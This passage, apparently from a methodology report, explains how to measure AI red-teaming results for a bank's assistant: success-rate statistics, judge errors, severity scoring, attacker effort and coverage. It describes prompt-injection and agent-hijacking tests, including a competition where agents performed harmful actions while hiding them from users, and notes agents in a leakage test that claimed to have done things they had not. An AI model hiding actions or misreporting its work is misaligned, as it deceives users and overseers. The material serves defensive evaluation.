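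Economists have studied when grouped data like this need wider error bars, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) cites that work for language model tests. One practical method is the bootstrap. The vendor draws 200 goals at random from its own list, allowing repeats, keeps all the attempts at each goal together, and recalculates the rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. That range is still rough with only four successful goals, so the vendor should publish that count beside it.

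The wide interval suits a claim about fraudsters' requests in general. If the claim covers only these 200 goals, the interval should be narrower, because it only has to account for the randomness of the replies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction for benchmarks. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it separates "benchmark accuracy", on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", across a broader population of similar questions.

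In a best-of-K rate, each goal counts as one success or failure, so the sample size is the number of goals, not the number of attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual bell-curve formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, is 33% to 46% for Vendor B's 79 successes in 200 goals, and roughly 1% to 31% for one success in 14 scenarios, as in Anthropic's computer-use test.

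An attack success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with the strongest safeguards on. If those scenarios were a random sample of a wider population, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But Anthropic selected the scenarios, so that limit does not necessarily apply to everything a browser might encounter.

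### What a report must state

Readers often cannot tell from a technical label which quantity a vendor measured. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which any version of an attack worked, while others use it for the success rate of the single best version across all goals. Published code often leaves out the calculation. Vendors need to record each attempt as they make it, because readers usually cannot determine what was measured from a summary written afterwards.

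For its rate to be comparable with another, a report must state at least:

- the version of the target system, with its settings, filters and tools;
- the threat model, including whether testers developed their attacks on this system and on the same goals that they used to calculate the rate;
- the success criteria, who or what judged the attempts, and how often that judge was wrong on this system's replies;
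- the number of goals, how the testers chose them, and which wider population, if any, they represent;
- what counted as one attempt, how many attempts each goal received, when testers stopped, and whether they learned from earlier attempts;
- whether the figure is a share of attempts, a one-try rate, a best-of-K rate (with K), or the rate for one attack applied to every goal;
- the counts behind the percentage, the interval and how the vendor calculated it, and the number of attempts and successes for each goal.

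The results for each goal take the most space, and a vendor may worry that publishing them would give readers a list of working attacks. The vendor can number the goals and omit their text, and readers can still see whether the successes came from four goals or a hundred.

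## Judging whether an attack succeeded and how serious it was

Suppose a tester at Vendor A asks the bank's assistant for a stranger's balance, and the assistant replies with an invented figure. No customer's data has leaked, but a judge that looks only for a pound sign followed by digits will count the attack as a success. The vendor should decide how to treat such cases before testing starts and choose a judge that can apply that decision. It then needs to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample, correct the attack success rate for the errors it finds, and settle the cases where people disagree.

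### Writing the success criteria

Researchers disagree about whether an attack succeeds when the model complies but its answer wouldn't work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated replies to harmful requests from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The raters ignored whether the instructions would work, so malicious code that could not run still counted as harmful.

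Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used a stricter standard when they tested leading models' safeguards against weapons and hacking requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave specific, usable help towards the attacker's original goal, so harmful instructions for some other task did not qualify. A reply that opened with an apology but went on to give the instructions was still counted as a success for the attacker.

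The lower bar for success suits claims about whether a model's safety training withstood the attack, while the higher bar comes closer to measuring whether an attacker gains anything. Neither required labellers to confirm that the instructions were correct.

StrongREJECT (2024), a test set with its own judge, drew attention to "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model agrees to help but provides nothing useful. It scores a refusal as zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. This improved on searching replies for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", though a convincing reply can still be wrong.

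Narrow criteria are easier to apply. When the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested whether AI agents leak data, they wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) preferred "No API keys were disclosed in any email" to a criterion about "sensitive information", which a judge would have to interpret. An API key is a password that one program uses to access another. The bank's criterion could be that the reply contains a figure from another customer's account record, which would exclude invented balances.

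### Choosing a judge

A simple rule could apply that criterion by comparing each reply with the account database. It would be fast and consistent but might miss a balance written out in words. A model can recognise the same information in many forms, but its mistakes are less predictable. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two model judges with human labels. Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, flagged many harmless answers. A GPT-based judge raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with the human labels overall, so a vendor choosing between them would have to decide which kind of error matters more.

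Using several model judges does not solve the problem of judge error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Disagreement among judges is still useful for choosing which replies a person should read, provided the person also reads some on which the judges agreed.

The judge should also be separate from any model that helps the attacker. Some attack software generates many replies and keeps the one that a scoring model rates as most harmful. If the same model then judges whether the attack succeeded, the software will tend to select replies that the model wrongly rates as harmful.

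### How judge errors change the rate

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

Let a be the true attack success rate. Real successes make up a share a of all attempts, and the judge flags TPR × a. Failures make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge flags FPR × (1 − a). The expected measured rate is the sum:

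measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If the true attack success rate is 1% and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the reported rate will be 0.009 + 0.0495, or 5.85%. In 10,000 attempts, the judge would flag 585 replies, of which 90 would be real successes and 495 would be false positives. The judge is right about 95% of the time, but failed attempts are so much more common than successes that most of the replies it flags are errors.

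Solving the equation for a gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here the correction gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But the vendor has to estimate the FPR from labelled replies. If people labelled 200 replies as failures and the judge had marked 10 of them as successes, the 95% interval around the 5% FPR would be about 2.7% to 9%. At 2.7% the corrected success rate is 3.6%, and at 9% it is negative, which is impossible. The correction is therefore unstable when the measured rate is close to the FPR. It is also unstable when the judge can barely distinguish successes from failures. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

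When successes are rare, people can check every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest. Suppose Vendor A's judge flagged 10 of 1,000 replies and a person confirms all 10. Someone then reads a random 200 of the other 990 and finds no missed successes. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 13 successes could remain among the 790 unread replies, so the success rate on these attempts is between 1% and 2.3%. This method takes 210 human verdicts and does not need the formula.

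### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two systems and still make a comparison between them unfair. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true attack success rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60.

By the equation, the judge must have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the system that scores 0.46, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the other. It catches more successful attacks on the second system but also raises more false alarms, so its accuracy is the same on both. A buyer who saw only the two scores would choose the first system for no good reason.

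The example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues point to real cases of uneven errors. Both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but this rarely happened with other models. Errors can also vary by attack, since attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce confused replies, which common judges tend to count as successes. In their comparison of two attacks, Huang and colleagues found that their judge had flagged replies containing only an end-of-text marker, and they removed those replies.

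A vendor therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates separately for each target system and attack method it compares. It also needs separate rates before and after repairs, because a new filter may change how refusals are worded and therefore which mistakes the judge makes.

### Model judges against human labels

Studies from 2025 and 2026 often report that judges agree with people on roughly nine replies in ten, but the errors differ greatly from judge to judge. *SARSteer* (2025), on models that process audio, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), on weaknesses related to time and language, both checked their judges against human labels, as did Timm and colleagues.

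| Study | Replies labelled | Agreement with people | Failures wrongly flagged | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 600 | 89.0% | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 86.7% | about 13% | about 13% |

If these error rates held for a system with a true attack success rate of 1%, the measured rate would be about 14.5% with the *SARSteer* judge and about 3% with Timm and colleagues' judge.

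The last two rows required recalculation because the published error rates use the wrong denominators for the correction equation. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 replies. The equation requires false positives as a share of real failures and false negatives as a share of real successes, which gives about 13% for each. *SARSteer* likewise reports its 3 missed successes as a share of all 500 replies, although only 186 of those were unsafe.

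How researchers choose which replies to label can distort the rates further. For the two models they could often break, Timm and colleagues balanced the sample between replies that their judge had flagged and those it had not. People confirmed 97% of the flagged replies as successes and found successes in 28% of the rest. If the same shares held in a full test where the judge flagged only 10% of all attempts, it would catch 28% of real successes, compared with 76% in the balanced sample. A vendor should label a random sample or weight the results to match the full test.

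The errors also varied by subject, with the judge missing 33% of successes on biological requests and 11% on cyber requests. The final labels contained no successes for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, the systems that were hardest to break, so the study cannot show how often the judge would miss a success on them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. Its 6,642 human labels cover five kinds of attack on four openly available models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges often did little better than chance. One judge was 45% accurate on plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate on those to the larger Gemma model.

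However, the study labelled only replies that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals, so its results don't mean that judges are wrong half the time in an ordinary test. They do matter for attack success rates, because vendors count flagged replies as successes. In one comparison, an attack that made many randomly altered attempts had the highest success rate before the study multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people considered harmful, and the lowest afterwards. That adjustment removes false alarms but does not restore successes that the judge missed.

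Two judges' counts of unsafe replies can also differ more in some languages than in others. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had two models judge the same replies in ten languages. They counted 9 and 8 unsafe replies in English, but 34 and 49 in Korean. In the same study, people labelled 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150. Those totals are close, but they do not show whether the people and the model flagged the same replies.

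### The Korean and Singaporean data-leakage test

The bank's assistant can change accounts as well as answer questions, so a judge has to look at its actions. Baek and colleagues tested three AI agents on 12 routine office and personal tasks, with no attacker involved. In one task, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and summarise the previous meeting. The notes included a private remark about suing that company, and the agent had to keep it out of any email to the company.

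Each institute built its own version of the test environment and ran every agent ten times on every task. A fourth model acted as both the user and the judge. It received the full record of an agent's actions and could check the actual text of a sent email instead of relying on the agent's account of what it had done.

The judge marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the relevant step. For example, an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything in it. For one agent in the Korean environment, this happened with 67 of 350 criteria on the tasks the Korean institute had designed. The agent met 80% of the remaining criteria. Counting the 67 as safe would have raised its score to 84% by giving it credit for steps it never reached.

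No agent handled every task correctly and safely. Human reviewers of the records found problems that the scores did not capture, including agents that claimed to have done things they had not and "interpretation gaps in automated judging". Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* says that automated and human evaluations may be inconsistent, a concern that followed an earlier joint test with other countries. Both environments used the same judge model, so comparing their results would not reveal a mistake that the model made in both.

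Two other studies measured how often people and judges agree about data leaks. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tested agents for businesses, the judge matched the majority of three people in 88% of cases. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, people thought the agent had used a piece of information and the judge did not, so this judge would tend to understate leaks. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports 92% agreement on whether any protected information leaked in 50 tasks, and attributes this to clear privacy rules and to requiring the judge to point to the leaked content. With only 50 tasks, the 95% interval is 81% to 97%.

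### When people disagree

Human labels are the standard for all these comparisons, but human labellers also disagree. Pairs of labellers in *CI-Work* agreed 84% to 86% of the time, so its judge differed from the human majority about as often as two labellers differed.

Two people who each call 90% of replies harmless would agree 82% of the time by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.80 for the labellers in Timm and colleagues' study and 0.69 for the two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*.

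The second Generative Red Team event (GRT 2), at DEF CON in August 2024, shows how hard it can be to judge attacks quickly. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants submitted 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the institute and its safety partners acted as the model's vendor and judged whether each reported problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* adds that participants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad results.

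Many participants, used to ordinary security work, submitted a single prompt that had worked once. The panel rejected most reports at the first stage of review, and after half a day it changed the rules. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced a new $50 prize for one valid prompt and raised the prize for a general flaw to $500. Participants then produced so many single-prompt jailbreaks that, at the end of the day, the panel stopped paying $50 for them. The number of accepted reports therefore reflects several sets of criteria and would be a poor measure of OLMo's safety.

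The stricter evidence requirement improved some reports. Farley, in *GRT2 Review*, describes adding nine examples and a percentage of incorrect replies before resubmitting. When the panel checked the records, it also found that some participants' arguments did not match their own data.

More evidence could not resolve every dispute. Whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information. Certain depictions of religious figures are illegal or taboo in some cultures and celebrated in others. The panel members also worked on the safety of the model they were defending, which gave them useful knowledge but possibly an interest in rejecting reports.

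A vendor can handle such disagreements by having two people label a sample separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settle any differences. Timm and colleagues had people relabel all 84 replies on which their judge and the original labeller disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The new labels differed from the original ones in 18 cases. Relabelling only the disputed replies misses cases where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake, so the vendor should also recheck some replies on which they agreed. Where people still disagree because their values differ, the vendor can report the success rate under each reading.

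### Scoring severity

An attack success rate counts getting the assistant to insult a customer the same as getting it to move a stranger's money, so the bank needs a separate judgement of how serious each finding is. The extra prize money at GRT 2 rewarded evidence that a flaw was general, whatever harm it might do, so the prizes did not provide that judgement.

Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. It turns a series of choices about a weakness into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, some choices describe how easy the weakness is to exploit, and others describe its effect on confidentiality, data integrity and system availability.

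Suppose an ordinary customer can make the bank's assistant reveal any other customer's balance. An analyst might rate this as an attack over the internet (0.85) with low complexity (0.77) that needs a basic login (0.62) and no action by anyone else (0.85). CVSS multiplies these weights together and by 8.22, which gives 2.84 for ease of exploitation. A high loss of confidentiality has a weight of 0.56, which CVSS multiplies by 6.42 to get 3.60 for impact. The total is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5, in the "medium" band.

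Another analyst could reasonably rate the attack's complexity as high if it works only once in a hundred attempts, and rate the exposure of one balance as a low loss of confidentiality. Those two choices reduce the score to 3.1, or "low". The score also depends on the CVSS version. CVSS 4.0 replaced the formula with a table based on expert rankings, and the first analyst's choices score 7.1, or "high", under that version.

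OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for what CVSS leaves out. Version 0.5, a 2025 draft for AI agents, starts with the CVSS 4.0 score. The analyst scores each of ten features that could make a weakness worse, such as the agent's autonomy, its access to tools and its unpredictability, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds up the results. The final score is the average of this total and the CVSS score, multiplied by a factor that reflects whether attackers already exploit the weakness.

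If the bank's assistant scores 4 out of 10 on these features and the last factor is 1, the result is (7.1 + 4) / 2, or about 5.6. Adding the AI-specific risks lowers the score because the draft's formula averages the two numbers. A vendor that quotes an AIVSS score should therefore state the version and show the CVSS score beside it.

The main argument for a single number is that a bank with 300 findings, for example, has to decide which to repair first, and a rough order is better than none. But CVSS and AIVSS do arithmetic on labels such as "low" and "high" as if the distances between them were known. CVSS also does not easily cover insults or dangerous medical advice, which may harm a person without affecting data or the computer system. FIRST itself tells users that CVSS measures severity, not risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and what the owner stands to lose.

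For the leaked balance, the vendor could give the bank the score, the choices used to calculate it, the share of attempts that worked, and the number of customers whose data an attacker could reach. If the bank thinks the analyst chose the wrong level of complexity, it can change that choice and recalculate the score without repeating the test.

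## Measuring how hard the attackers tried

The bank needs to record the effort behind each result. A specialist with a week might achieve most of the attack goals against its assistant, even if a trainee with an afternoon and a list of attacks copied from the internet achieved none.

Attempts, hours and money are easy to count, but the vendor also has to describe the testers' expertise, their access to the system, and whether they could adapt their attacks during testing. One kind of effort does not easily replace another. In one comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defences for language models, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human red teamers 100%. The humans were scored as a group, so their result partly reflects how many people took part.

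### The US agent-hijacking evaluation

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, measured how much an agent's failure rate can change when only the attacks change. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government center within NIST that tests AI models. The evaluation tested agents running on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. Developers have since replaced that model several times, so its failure rates are out of date.

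Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection in which hidden instructions make an agent do something harmful. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Each scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one from the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding more serious malicious tasks, such as sending all of a user's files to a stranger.

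The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the office setting, and tested them on other user tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Holding tasks back matters because an attack may work well only on the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not used for development. Anyone who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated what a capable attacker could do. But CAISI did not say how many hours the red teamers needed, so the result is weaker evidence about what a lone fraudster with little time could do.

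CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affected success on five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. If every task had the same 57% chance, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The average also doesn't show differences in harm. Running a malicious program was dangerous and often succeeded, while stealing large amounts of data rarely worked but would have been serious.

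### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same prepared attacks on every system. It is easy to repeat and can show whether an old weakness has returned. But recent work has found that defences that pass fixed tests often fail against adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

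*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference for seven agents that read web pages, on a sample of 1,024 tasks. Each task came with a prepared attack. If that failed, the attacker could revise it, up to 64 attempts. The table shows three of the seven agents.

| Model | Prepared attack, one attempt | Most that 64 repeats could achieve | Revised attacks, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
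| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

On the fixed test, Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5. Once the attacker could revise its attacks, Kimi K2 failed on nearly every task and Sonnet 5 on fewer than a third.

The third column is calculated from the one-try rate, not measured. It gives the highest best-of-64 rate possible if the attacker only repeated the prepared attack and the attempts were independent. For GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, the measured best-of-64 rate is far above that maximum, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the increase. Kimi K2's one-try rate is based on only about six successes, but doubling that rate would raise the maximum only to 53%. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could explain the whole increase, so the figures do not show how much the revisions helped.

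*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared adapting an attack with repeating it. An attacking model had up to ten turns at each of 100 harmful requests and learned after every turn whether it had got past the safeguards. In the first experiments, it did no better than if it had repeated its first turn independently. The researchers then improved the attacker's instructions, which raised its success rate on a single turn from 20% to 26%. A vendor that charges extra for adaptive testing should therefore show that such testing succeeds more often than repetition with the same number of attempts.

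An adaptive search can do worse than a prepared attack. This happened on some of the defences in *AutoDojo* (2026), mostly weak ones that failed against both kinds of attack. The search had to produce new text, whereas a real attacker could also reuse a prepared attack. A vendor can avoid this problem by running the prepared attacks too and counting an attack goal as achieved if either method works.

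The bank also cannot estimate the success rate of adaptive attacks by adding a standard amount to a fixed-test result, because the increase varies by defence and by model. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 15.9% to 80.6% against one defence, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% against another, so the increase can be largest where the fixed test gave the most reassuring result. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports an average increase across defences of 20 percentage points on one small model and 11.5 on another.

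### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red teaming competitions, has recorded this kind of effort on a large scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored the competition, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, with at least one success against each.

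The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which agents used business tools, edited software or operated a computer screen. Participants controlled part of one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave the user a reply that did not reveal it. A program checked the action and an AI judge checked the reply.

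After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. The rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest. The main results cover 37 of the scenarios. Participants eventually beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all of them and Opus 4.5 on 13. Gemini's rate was 16.2% in scenarios where it operated a screen, so the bank could have learned little about a text-only assistant from Gemini's overall score.

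The pooled 3.2% depends heavily on how participants worked. They could try an attack, see the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging, and the rate counts every try, submitted or not. Someone who tried 99 ideas that failed before finding one that worked would have a success rate of 1%, while someone who copied the finished attack might succeed the first time. Participants submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded.

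The figure also mixes beginners with experts. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person contributed 63 almost identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Some models' rates might have been noticeably different if that person had not entered.

The ranking of models is more reliable than the rates. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, Opus 4.5 was again the strongest, failing 2.5% of the time. Many attacks did not work again even on the model they had originally beaten, which is a reason to repeat an apparent success before reporting it as dependable.

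The reruns also show a danger in reusing old attacks. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A vendor that collects its attacks from weak systems may therefore report zero successful attacks on a strong one without testing it seriously.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to this type of attack, which is too strong a term for averages over people of very different ability. Participants also had only one message in which to succeed, and a skilled attacker could do much better than 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues chose the term because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers would usually know less. The organisers also asked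 developers to switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

Participants showed little sign of running out of ideas. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so a longer competition would probably have found more. Gray Swan has since held several more rounds, including one in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also started a three-week contest against agents as companies release them, which should be closer to the system a bank would buy.

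### Expert hours to a first success

UK AISI has measured how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards, rather than how many attempts they make. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

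An attack success rate would not have shown this improvement, because the experts broke both models and the finished attacks worked about equally well. Time is also easy for a buyer to understand. The bank could ask whether seven hours of expert work would be worthwhile to a fraudster, though UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

The measure is still crude, and Xander Davies of UK AISI called it "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He gave the example of a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A single time is therefore useful only when reported with the model and the type of request.

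The result also depends on what the experts already know. They broke the first model in 10 minutes because they could use a publicly known attack, while the second required a new one. If somebody publishes the new attack, the next person may need only minutes, even though the model hasn't changed. Davies also said his team develops more sophisticated methods as defences improve. Seven hours of work may therefore represent more skill in one year than in the year before.

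Vendors should also report the results of testers who failed to break the assistant, because an average of only the successful times can make it look easier to break than it is. Suppose a vendor gives five testers 20 hours each, and three of them break the assistant after 2, 6 and 11 hours. Those three times average 6.3 hours, but the median for all five testers is 11 hours, since the other two would have needed more than 20.

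### Cost per success

Criminals usually care about money, so the cost of a successful attack would often be the most useful figure for a bank. Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate for a commercial AI system. The Gray Swan prize pool works out at about $4.60 per successful attack, but this is a poor guide to an attacker's costs because it leaves out the participants' time and the price of running the models, and counts successes against the weakest and strongest models equally.

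The average also depends on how often an attacker can reuse a method. Suppose a fraudster pays a specialist $3,000 to develop an attack on the bank's assistant, and each use costs $1. If the attack works on 1,000 accounts, the cost is $4 per account. If the bank blocks it after ten, the cost is $301 per account. A vendor should therefore report the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of reusing it. The bank can then estimate how much its monitoring would add to the fraudster's costs.

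Cost figures go out of date quickly when the attacker is a computer program, because AI model prices can change within months. The number of model calls and the amount of text they process are better for comparing results over time, and the bank can use them to work out the cost at current prices.

### Success as attempts accumulate

Attempts are the easiest of the three measures to count. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, shows how success grew with the number of attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes.

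These curves are comparable only if the attempts are of similar quality. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacking tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, on coding tasks. The newer model may have been weaker, but the attacker may also have been stronger or the tasks harder, and the two percentages are not enough to tell which.

Using the same number of attempts on each model removes one source of confusion. The earlier comparison of Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol used 15 attempts for one model and one for the other. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the figures for 15 attempts on each, which are 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol. The difference is much clearer, though the figures come from Anthropic's own document. Gray Swan also gives developers the competition attacks on their own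 models, so a developer that trains on them may do better against similar attacks than against new ones.

OpenAI's results for Sol are averages over attempts, not best-of-K rates. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks hidden in material the model read succeeded 3.77% of the time.

If testers work by hand, hours are usually more informative than the number of attempts, because one attempt may take a minute or a day to prepare. For automated attacks, the number of attempts is more useful, as long as the vendor names the version of the attacking software. A vendor that combines manual and automated testing should report both hours and attempts.

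### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the bank repairs its assistant, and Vendor A makes 300 new attempts without a single success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 300 independent attempts fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on the true success rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%

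For a large number of attempts n, the bound is roughly 3/n, so Vendor A would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower it to 0.1%.

If the true rate is 1%, the best-of-50 rate could still be close to Vendor B's original 39.5%, so Vendor A's clean result does not show that the repairs would stop a persistent fraudster.

The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If Vendor A made ten attempts at each of 30 goals, and the assistant always responds to the same goal in the same way, the 300 attempts provide only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5%. In practice, the upper bound will usually lie between 1% and 9.5%, depending on how much the responses to the same goal vary.

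Adaptive testers' attempts are not independent, so one solution is to treat a whole search as a single trial. If ten separate teams each spend 20 hours on the assistant and all fail, the chance that another similar team would succeed in 20 hours could still be as high as 26%. This is a loose upper limit for 200 hours of work, but it applies to a sustained search, while 300 quick attempts would only limit the estimated success rate of a single quick attempt.

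The bound applies only to attacks like those the vendor tried. If Vendor A used only published attacks, its 1% applies only to more attempts of that kind, and CAISI's evaluation showed how different the rate for new attacks can be. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.05%, but he warned that a more sophisticated approach might still get through. He advised against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

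## Measuring coverage, missed weaknesses and the red team's skill

Vendor A may have spent all 300 of its failed attempts asking for balances in English and never tested the tool that changes a customer's address. The bank therefore needs to know what the vendor tested and how much a better team would have found in the same areas.

### Building a coverage table

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", all the ways it could cause harm. A coverage table turns that aim into a checkable list. Each row combines a risk, a part of the system, a class of attack, a language and a user group, and records what the testers did for that combination.

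The bank can take the system parts from OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, which divides AI agents into four layers: the model's reasoning, its tools, the underlying infrastructure, and messages between agents. It can take the attack classes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release listed about 101 techniques, or 170 with their sub-techniques.

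Those counts change often. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that a single project contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. A vendor that tested 60 of 101 techniques could claim 59% coverage. If the next release added ten techniques, the same tests would cover 54%, so a coverage table has to name its ATLAS release. It should also list the techniques that do not apply, with a reason for each. For example, a bank that buys its model from a developer usually cannot test how someone might tamper with the training data.

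ATLAS describes what attackers do, so the bank has to add failures that need no attacker, such as a false promise to an honest customer. CSET suggests that the owner can shorten this part of the list by closely restricting what a system may do and using red teaming to find the boundaries, instead of writing down everything it must not do. The bank's assistant might have 15 permitted actions, which are much easier to list in full than every possible misbehaviour.

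Even a modest table with eight risks, four system parts, ten attack classes, three languages and three user groups has 2,880 combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as each risk with each attack class and each language with each system part. Here that takes at least 80 tests, but it can miss a weakness that appears only when three particular conditions occur together.

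Part of the bank's table might look like this:

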